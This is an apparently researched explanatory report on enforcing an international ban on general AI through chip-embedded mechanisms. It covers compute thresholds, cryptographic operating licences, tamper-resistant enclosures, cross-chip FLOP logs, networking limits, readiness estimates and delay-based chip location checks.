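# Durability of Chip-Embedded Enforcement of a Ban on General AI

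## What does it mean to enforce a ban on general AI through chips?

A ban on general AI forbids developing AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, while allowing narrow tools, such as software that steers a car, reads a medical scan or predicts the shape of a protein. Several organisations have drafted such bans, but all of them are hard to enforce because the forbidden object is a file of numbers, which people can copy, hide or send abroad. A government that signed the ban would therefore have little reason to trust that its rivals were complying.

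Most drafters therefore target the hardware. To build powerful models, developers need thousands of AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models. Inspectors can find and count these chips. Engineers could also build part of the enforcement into them. A chip-embedded mechanism is a feature in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) or its enclosure that reports or restricts what the chip does. One example is the operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip stops or slows down. Other mechanisms check where a chip is or cap how much it computes. The regime is the ban together with the states, rules, inspectors and chip mechanisms that enforce it.

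One plan would keep the regime in place for 20 years, and another for "potentially decades." Over that time, most of the chips now in use will become scrap, fabs will open in new places, algorithms will need less computing for the same result, and governments will change several times.

### Why regulators look at chips

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it data, measures the error in its output, and makes small adjustments to the parameters, repeating this until the output is good. Using the trained model to produce answers is called inference. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, connected by very fast links because they constantly exchange results. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of that computation, but a service with millions of users also needs a great many chips.

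*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power (compute) is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of equipment and a lot of electricity. BLOOM, a language model that is small by current standards, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. Compute is also excludable, since a state can deny chips to a buyer through export controls, and quantifiable, since engineers can count the operations. Detectability is the weakest of the three reasons, because power readings alone do not distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, and Ansari points out that nobody has published error rates for detection by power use.

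Compute is also concentrated. Scientific advisers to the UN note in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that only a small number of companies have enough of it to matter. The supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them in factories called fabs. The critical tool in a fab is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the ones TSMC uses for these chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, stresses this bottleneck in its *Summary* of a draft treaty.

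Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that chips are in one way easier to manage than uranium, because a manufacturer can build security into them. Phone makers already do this, using secret keys inside the phone to block unapproved operating systems and disable stolen phones.

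### Counting compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Most proposals are hard to follow if the two are confused.

Chips vary in speed, so drafters count them in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. An earlier MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, rates the H100 at 990 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the chip runs about twice as fast, at roughly 1,980 trillion FLOP per second. A violator might well train in 8-bit to save time, so under the draft inspectors would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

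How long a run takes follows from four quantities:

t = C / (N × s × u)

Here t is the time in seconds, C is the run's compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and u is the utilisation, the share of that speed a chip reaches in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so u is always below 100%.

With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 1.27 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 79 million seconds, or two and a half years. With 1,000 H100s it takes about 15 days. MIRI estimates 730 days for 16 chips, which corresponds to 50% utilisation.

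Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 of them would have cost about $31 million, which many companies and nearly every state could afford. A ban can stop them only if someone notices the cluster or if the chips stop working.

### The proposals that need enforcement to last

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The stated target is superintelligence, AI far better than people at every cognitive task, but the agreement is meant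 to halt progress before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research, so in practice it would ban general AI.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and MIRI's staff admit they are gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little with the algorithms that exist when the agreement starts.

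A count of operations doesn't show what they are for, so it can't distinguish a protein model from a general one. People therefore have to decide which narrow tools to permit. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical body could authorise specialised runs for purposes such as medicine.

Scher and colleagues set no end date. They would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and strong controls on misuse were in place. They think five years might be too short. The parties would review the agreement every three years. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, and during that time the others could act to make sure it kept no capacity to build superintelligence.

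Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They regard remote checks as immature and easy to evade while nobody knows where the chips are, since an owner could decline to install the new firmware. Eventually they want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, because finer control would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. Their draft also restricts research on better algorithms and more efficient chips, which no chip-embedded mechanism could enforce.

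Scher and colleagues would let chips survive, so they accept a short breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to go from deciding to break the ban to finishing a forbidden system. They estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version to preserve the safe use of existing models, and they rely on quick detection of violations and a willingness to act on it.

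Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies on the chips much sooner. Its plan caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, and the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By the formula, 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 40 years to reach the training cap, and even 100,000 would need about five months. A higher cap is easier to enforce because a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but it allows much more capable models.

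The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* propose that the US government first ask companies to stop any new run above the cap. Within about a year, chip makers would have to meet new requirements, and any fast-linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (very roughly 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor, by default the company that sold the chips, would receive usage data from them and grant or withhold further computation. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would then take over the oversight, with power to lower the cap if algorithms improve or raise it if AI becomes provably safe. Models above the caps would stay prohibited until states agreed to lift those caps.

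Aguirre's compute caps are meant to block superintelligence. For general AI below the caps, Aguirre relies mainly on courts and regulators, with the heaviest liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre considers compute too blunt a measure to catch all dangerous general AI unless the cap is quite low. The caps will also become harder to maintain over the next decade as hardware gets cheaper, Aguirre expects, and *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?* concedes that compute rules "won't work forever".

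The campaign group ControlAI gives the most definite timeline. The first of the three phases in its plan, *A Narrow Path*, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. According to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique that tests the plan against Chinese politics, the main enforcers would be independent national regulators with the power to halt training runs and revoke licences. Cloud companies would also have to check their customers' identities and be able to shut models down, and chip-embedded mechanisms would supplement these measures. In a separate brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI asks for a training licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and a compute licence for data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a speed that about 50 H100s reach with 8-bit numbers. These thresholds determine when a licence is needed, and ControlAI defines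 the forbidden systems separately, by what they can do.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the purest case of enforcement by chip, a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would halt at a fixed number of FLOP and run only under licences that work offline. A chip registry and controls on chip production would support these restrictions.

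### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has adopted a ban on general AI, and no AI chip ships with a lock that rival states could rely on in a treaty. Governments that use FLOP thresholds impose duties on developers who cross them. For example, a developer who trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP must give the European Union risk assessments and incident reports, and the regulators rely on the developer's own figures. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist, and added a staged version that starts with transparency measures.

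Researchers disagree about how ready the hardware is. Aguirre holds that current chips already contain what a first version needs. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that credible mechanisms exist but that the hardware ones need more work. Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware mechanisms, is less optimistic. The ones a treaty would need most, such as counting FLOP on the chip and enforcing a limit there, are the least mature. The H100 does have counters for FLOP, data traffic and power, but its designers meant them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. They might be enough for companies that want to comply, but would be weak against a state that does not. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper mechanisms, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely enough. If the firms started now, the chips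 would be widespread enough sometime between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

Enforcement through chips is currently limited to tracking, which is meant to catch smugglers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as part of a push on export controls. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses server data and signal delays to estimate whether they are where they should be. The software verifies the chips' identity and location for government audits but does not limit how they are used.

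Congress may go slightly further by passing the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips. In November it was still a bill, one of three that senators were considering for the annual defence act. The chip industry's trade association had told lawmakers in March that such mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, Nvidia's staff privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) includes both remarks. Even if the bill passes, it will not require a way to disable chips remotely or restrict where they work. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, points out that its text rules out any reading that would require "a kill switch or geofencing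 mechanism".

### What has to stay true

The run-time formula shows how a regime could wear out even if everyone built the locks tomorrow. Better algorithms reduce C, the compute that a dangerous system needs. Old chips and chips from outside fabs add to N, and each new generation of hardware raises s. The locks themselves may also break, or the states behind them may fall out over who holds the keys. For chips to carry a ban for decades, six conditions have to hold:

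1. The mechanism resists attack, including attack by a state that has the chip in its own laboratory.
2. The keys behind the licences stay secret and valid, and governments go on accepting whoever holds them.
3. Chips without a working mechanism wear out or leave service until too few remain to matter.
4. No fab outside the regime begins to supply AI chips in quantity.
5. The mechanism fits the new kinds of hardware that developers come to use.
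6. The compute limit still separates narrow tools from general AI.

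## How do chip licences and usage limits work?

A chip with an operating licence stops working unless the licence is renewed, just as a train's dead man's switch applies the brakes unless the driver keeps holding it. A remote "off" command would be simpler, but it might never reach a chip that a violator has moved into a shielded building with no internet connection.

Licences rely on public-key cryptography, which uses a pair of matching keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. The authority that grants licences, perhaps a regulator or a group of states, keeps the private key, and the manufacturer builds the public key into every chip.

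### A licence from request to expiry

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the whole exchange:

1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero, so it can't compute anything yet.
2. The chip generates a random number, called a nonce, and its owner sends the nonce to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with the private key and sends the licence back.
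4. The chip checks the signature against the stored public key and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
5. If both are right, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long. If a million chips each contained 10,000 separate locks, and every lock got two licences a day for five years, the authority would sign about 36 trillion licences. The probability that a new nonce matched an old one would still be about 10⁻²⁵.

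*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarises Petrie's earlier firmware design, which uses serial numbers instead. Each licence names one chip and carries a number, and the chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than that of the last one it used. This works only if the chip has memory that the owner can't reset.

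The chip stores no private key, so an attacker who opens it finds nothing they could use to forge licences. The owner can also carry the messages by any route. Petrie would make licences last for days to give operators time to restore a lost connection, and in an emergency someone could bring the licences on a storage device.

Designers can make a licence expire on a date or after a certain amount of work. An expiry date requires a clock that the owner can't turn back, whereas a work allowance requires only a counter. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, uses both and requires the allowance to be in a unit that the hardware can meter, such as FLOP, running time or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The chip couldn't enforce a licence for "medical research", so someone at the authority has to decide what the research is and translate that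 decision into a number.

O'Gara and colleagues write that a chip could count arithmetic operations (FLOP), data moved to and from memory, traffic to other chips, energy, and clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work). Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles because they are easy to track and hard to falsify. They only approximate FLOP, since a chip uses cycles even while waiting for data. Counting several quantities at once would make tampering harder and would let regulators switch to another measure if AI development came to depend on a different resource.

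The size of the allowance determines how long a state can keep using its chips after it expels the inspectors. An H100 running at full speed with 8-bit numbers performs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. If the authority grants that much at a time, the state can run its chips at full speed for one more day. If it grants a month's worth, 1,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes them about 15 days. Shorter licences need more frequent renewal, so the renewal service has to be very reliable. An owner might try to save up allowance on idle chips, but in Petrie's design the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

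### Embedded off-switches: thousands of locks per chip

A single lock would give an attacker only one thing to disable, so Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block runs the whole exchange by itself, with its own nonce and allowance, and controls a small but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as an addition or a switch that sends data left or right. If a block has no allowance, its piece stops working and the chip's results come out wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

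In each block, a compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and the random number generator adds a few dozen more. Petrie rounds this to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari thinks 40,000 is a tight limit. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that protecting such circuits against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage takes extra area, power and design effort. The extra area, at least, seems manageable, because blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of the chip. Ansari also objects that the blocks are exposed and spread across the chip, with no single barrier around them.

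Designers would also have to check that every path through the chip passes through several blocks. Otherwise an attacker could rewrite a program to use only the unguarded paths.

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a covert private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips is harder, and Petrie treats it as an ambition for the design. The blocks must be built into the silicon, so nobody could add them to existing chips.

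### FlexHEG: one processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes FlexHEG, a design that does all of the checking inside one sealed enclosure. The enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small second computer called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, and can inspect the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt them, and sign statements about them.

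Besides checking licences, the guarantee processor could certify that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure, which matters to states that want to prove compliance but keep their methods secret. It can also enforce a set of rules, and the people who control the rules can change them by sending new firmware. Devices would have to install an update regularly, for example every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the chip.

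That makes FlexHEG the most adaptable of the designs, which is valuable for a regime meant to last for decades. If better algorithms made a compute limit too generous, the limit could be lowered on every chip without replacing hardware. The design leaves open who sets the rules, which could be the owner alone or a quorum of states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range.

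The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from tampering by its owner. One version has a fine conductive mesh in the walls and sensors that detect when someone cuts it. The device then wipes its secret keys, and can also blow a large number of microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The sensors work separately from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger the destruction remotely. These protections are much less certain to withstand tampering in a state's own laboratory.

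A sealed box makes chips in a data centre harder to cool and repair. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the walls must let that heat out without leaving a hole for an attacker's tools. Technicians can't open the box to make repairs. Designers could put many chips in one enclosure, which is quicker to build, but then a failed chip affects the others and a successful break-in unlocks them all.

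Encryption also reduces performance, by an amount that depends on where the guarantee processor sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic would take work equal to about 3% of an H100's computing power on its fast links to neighbouring chips, 0.5% on its slower connection to the wider network and 11% on the connection to its own memory. They suggest that developers might ordinarily accept a cost increase of 1–2%, rising to 5% if a regulation required it and perhaps 20% with strong political support. On those figures, the network connection is the obvious place for the guarantee processor.

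Another advantage of the network connection is that a third party could add the guarantee processor. Data centres already swap in network cards from different manufacturers, so an outside firm could build a card that contains the processor and fit it to existing servers. But an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily, so the retrofit also needs an enclosure. Ansari sees a similar trade-off in the whole design, where one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks but is also a single point of failure.

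### Offline licensing with the parts chips already have

The cheapest approach adds no new hardware. The H100 already has usage counters and secure boot, which checks that firmware carries the manufacturer's signature before running it. Nvidia could write firmware that reads the counters, requests licences and slows the chip down when it has no licence.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, proposed such a scheme in January 2024 under the name offline licensing. Ansari reports that an unlicensed chip in their scheme falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of Intel processors, is a commercial precedent.

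Whether cutting unlicensed chips to 1 per cent of their normal performance is enough to enforce a ban depends on how many chips the violator has. A thousand unlicensed H100s would do the work of ten, which is too little to matter. A hundred thousand would do the work of a thousand, and by the run-time formula they could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, provided the slowdown did not disrupt communication between them. If a state had a large stock of chips, the ban would require unlicensed chips to stop completely or slow down much further.

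Firmware can also make a licence conditional on evidence of compliance. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which the authority renews a chip's licence only after auditors receive proof that the chip's recent work followed the rules. This would allow some control over future use without changing the hardware.

The weakness of this approach is that engineers designed these features for other purposes. Secure boot, for example, is meant to protect cloud customers from hackers. Disturbing a chip's voltage at the right moment can sometimes make it accept unsigned firmware. Ansari rates this approach as the weakest of the three against a determined opponent. Ansari recommends it for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and recommends enclosed guarantee processors for international verification.

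### Counting the FLOP of a whole training run

The mechanisms described so far apply to individual chips, but a training run uses thousands. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, points out that a ban can set its threshold as a total amount of computation or as a speed. A total is much harder for chips to enforce.

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If 1,000 chips share a training run of that size, each performs only 10²¹ FLOP, which an H100 also performs in about 15 days of answering customers' questions. Because the count on each chip is the same in both cases, the chips have to identify which of them worked on the same model to enforce the limit.

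Petrie and Aarne's method attaches a count of computation to the data. Each guarantee processor starts with an empty log. Whenever its chip sends data to another chip, the log goes with it, listing how many FLOP each contributing chip has performed. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher figure for chips already listed. The log always includes all the computation that could have influenced the data on that chip.

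The log needs a separate entry for each chip because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, it gets the correct total of 3,000. The log for a million chips takes only about 30 megabytes.

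A developer could still cheat by stopping a run just below the limit, saving the half-trained model, and loading it later as if it were fresh data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering. They propose that an auditor vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or that the chips accept such data only after a delay. If chips halted at 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay was three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ in instalments would need about 30 months. The delay would greatly slow the developer but would not prevent the full run.

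The method also assumes that each chip's count is right. A guarantee processor could get that count from the chip's counters, the code it sees running, or power use, and an attacker would try to falsify whichever source it relied on. Petrie and Aarne would therefore compare several sources.

### Limits on chip-to-chip networking

Chips that can't exchange data quickly can't easily train a large model together, so limiting their connections restricts training without anyone having to count usage. In the "fixed set" proposal, also from Kulp and colleagues, the manufacturer or regulator authorises a particular group of chips, called a pod, that communicate at full speed with one another and very slowly with everything else. Ansari cites an idea from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau that would cap the outside connection at 1 gigabyte per second. An H100's fast links carry 900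 gigabytes per second, so a pod would be nearly cut off from other pods.

Pods, groups of chips that can communicate quickly only with each other, would suit the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. That ban lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If those chips were in pods, an owner who secretly collected a hundred such groups would find them hard to combine.

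Fixed sets make it hard to replace broken chips, because large clusters lose some chips all the time and every replacement would need authorisation. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version with an adjustable cap on connections. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect. A regulator sets how many others each chip may connect to, and can raise or lower the number later.

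Designers also have to decide which component checks the size of a cluster. A network card or a switch can detect only the devices directly attached to it, so it can't measure the whole cluster. Management software can, but the owner controls that software. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips encrypt everything they send, so that an authority can limit the size of a cluster by limiting who receives the keys. Petrie and Aarne describe how this would work for FlexHEG. Before a job starts, the developer declares which chips will exchange data, the guarantee processors request permission from an outside authority, and only the approved chips get the keys to read the traffic.

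An attacker might need to break only a few devices to defeat networking limits. During training, groups of chips can work on separate batches of data and then share averaged adjustments to the model. A handful of compromised chips could carry those averages between pods that are supposed to be separate. To defeat licences, the attacker has to break every chip individually. Newer training methods that need far less communication weaken networking limits further, but O'Gara and colleagues expect them to have much less effect on licences. Ansari says nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training but still allow ordinary scientific computing.

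### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level because they have both an easy and a hard version.

| Ansari's rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable: prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers' usage records; recognising AI training from usage patterns (with cooperative customers); coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cloud providers' power to cut off customers; export controls; licensing of training runs by paperwork |
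| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registries; remote checks that use existing commercial security features; limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip; full controls on chip production |
| Requires research and development: plausible, but no working prototype | FLOP counting on the chip; proof of how a developer trained a model; FlexHEG claims; off-switches; remote disabling; hardware-enforced licences; remote checks that withstand a hostile state |
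| Speculative: a concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties sign; networking limits built into the chip |

Most of what governments could use today involves inspectors, records and paperwork. All the mechanisms in which the chip itself enforces a rule are in the lower half of the table. Approval by several parties is in the bottom row. That is a particular problem for a ban between rivals, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other hold the only key.

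The ratings come from a review of published work, and where sources disagreed Ansari chose the more cautious one, so the ratings may understate what chip companies have built privately. The public record has changed only a little. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, which can help to identify what the chip is doing but is a long way from a lock. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. It proposes a chip that normally runs at full speed and slows down only when necessary, because a complete shutdown would also interrupt harmless work on the same system.

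Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Both estimates come from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The 18-month figure depends on serious effort by the leading chip firms. CNAS found that leading chips already had many of the necessary parts and that the main difficulty was making them secure against tampering.

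Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range using a different method. They allow one to four years to get the hardware into all leading chip designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates is how long an old generation of chips stays useful for frontier development after a new one comes out. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if work started now, the change would be complete between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. They had hoped for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030.

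Even the longer figures are probably too short for a ban. Epoch AI's estimate describes when old chips stop mattering to frontier companies, which need ever more compute. A violator who wants to exceed a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't need to keep up with competitors, so an H100 that still works in 2034 will be as useful for that as it is now. Petrie and Aarne also warn that old chips would take longer to displace if growth in computing power slowed, which a ban on large training runs might well cause.

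### Whether licences need new hardware

Firmware could be ready much sooner than special chips. Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher and co-author of the RAND paper, has cautioned that software or firmware could do much of what people want from new hardware. He thinks new hardware is worth building only if it resists tampering and enforces the rule from the moment of sale.

Heim's caution applies most clearly to verification. Many processors already contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can prove to an outsider which program it ran. With that and some logging software, a company could show a regulator how it trained a model without a new kind of chip. Petrie and Aarne agree that this would be quick to deploy and might be secure enough for domestic rules.

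A ban needs more than a trusted execution environment, which can prove that an approved program ran but can't prevent the owner from running a different one. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank, also argues that monitoring without a basis in hardware can be undermined in many cheap ways. Purely mathematical proofs would avoid the problem, but IFP considers the computation they require far too great for AI workloads.

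The lock should be active before a chip is sold, because an owner who already has a working chip can decline to install licensing firmware. A chip that leaves the factory locked won't run until its first licence arrives, even if a smuggler steals it. Firmware can lock new chips this way too, if the manufacturer loads it before shipping and the chip accepts no older version. CNAS accordingly recommends starting with licensing firmware on exported chips, then making the chips tamper-evident so that inspectors can detect interference, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof.

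## Can a chip prove where it is?

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing access to AI chips, which requires a reliable list of where the chips are. The list goes out of date whenever an owner sells or moves chips. Location verification, in which an outside party checks where a chip is, could keep the list current between visits.

GPS is a poor way to prove where a chip is. Satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, and an owner can fake them. One working attack on GPS cost researchers about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Brass and Aarne recommend timing a signal instead.

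### From delay to distance

A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that the manufacturer put inside it, and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature with the matching public key and notes how long the exchange took. Engineers call such an exchange a ping. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

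D ≤ v × t / 2

Here D is the distance from the landmark to the chip, t is the round-trip time, and v is the signal's speed. Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds (ms), the signal had at most 10 ms each way, so the chip is within 3,000 km of the landmark, or within about 2,000 km if the signal went through fibre. The chip also needs some of the 20 ms to compute its signature, so the true distance is smaller. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

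IAPS gives an example using real network delays. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 ms each way, so at fibre speed the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company secretly sells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 ms each way. The chip could then be up to 4,848 km away, a range that includes most of China, so the regulator has a reason to investigate.

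An owner can slow a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away, so the circle of possible locations grows and still contains the chip. A regulator can therefore require owners to prove that their chips are outside forbidden areas, and treat any chip without that proof as suspect. Checking only whether the delay is consistent with the declared address is much weaker. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a chip declared to be in Gdansk but located in Kaliningrad could pass that test with a slightly slow reply.

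Delay must also be treated only as an upper limit on distance. Some geolocation software instead uses it to estimate distance and picks the location that fits best, so an owner can shift the result by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites attacks on such software that moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km and escaped detection 74% of the time.

### Slow networks and fast relays

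The physics is reliable, but the internet adds delays, and signals rarely take the shortest path. One signal IAPS traced from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. The average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, which could be anywhere on Earth.

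The results are much better with well-placed landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test in which the delays from a cloud chip fitted its true location and ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world, but not the other two.

A regulator also has to choose what signal speed to assume. If the rule assumes fibre, a violator could try to beat it with a radio or laser link, which is faster. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka in a straight line. Even through a perfectly straight fibre, a signal would take 6.8 ms each way, too slow to pass for the chip in Tokyo, but a laser link could in principle take about 4.5 ms. IAPS thinks this would take a great deal of effort, and that switching between fibre and laser might use up the time saved.

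Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum closes the loophole, but it would increase the Tokyo chip's limit from 933 km to about 1,400 km, a radius that includes part of north-eastern China. IAPS expects that honest chips might fail this stricter test more than half the time unless regulators calibrate the landmarks carefully.

The time a compliant chip takes to reply also varies from one moment to the next. A regulator who wants to avoid false alarms sets the deadline above the slowest normal reply time, which leaves slack that a violator can exploit. Someone at the approved site can forward the challenge over fibre to a chip elsewhere and send the answer back. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate in *5G CATS* that each millisecond of slack allows the chip to be about 100 km away.

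One proposal is to reduce the slack in reply times by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that replies bypass the owner's server and its internet connection. In simulations that assumed a mobile cell with no other traffic, the spread of honest reply times fell to 2.6 ms, enough to hide about 260 km of fibre. The verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, the relay had to be 2,000 km long before the verifier rejected every reply.

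### The key and the chip

A correct reply shows that the private key is inside the circle, but it shows that the chip is there only if the key has not been copied out of it. Anyone who copied the key could install it in an ordinary server near the landmark and run the chip on another continent, and the location check would still pass.

A location check relies on a private key stored in a chip held by the person the check is meant to constrain, who may try to extract it. Petrie's off-switches avoid this weakness because they store no private key in the chip. Petrie and colleagues expect location pings to be much more trustworthy if the chip is physically protected against key extraction.

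The proposed sealed enclosure would also offer some privacy. A chip inside it could ping the landmarks without identifying itself, work out its own position, and sign a statement that it is in an allowed area. A government that wanted to keep its data centres secret might accept this more readily than a foreign server that records the chips' locations.

### How pings compare with the alternatives

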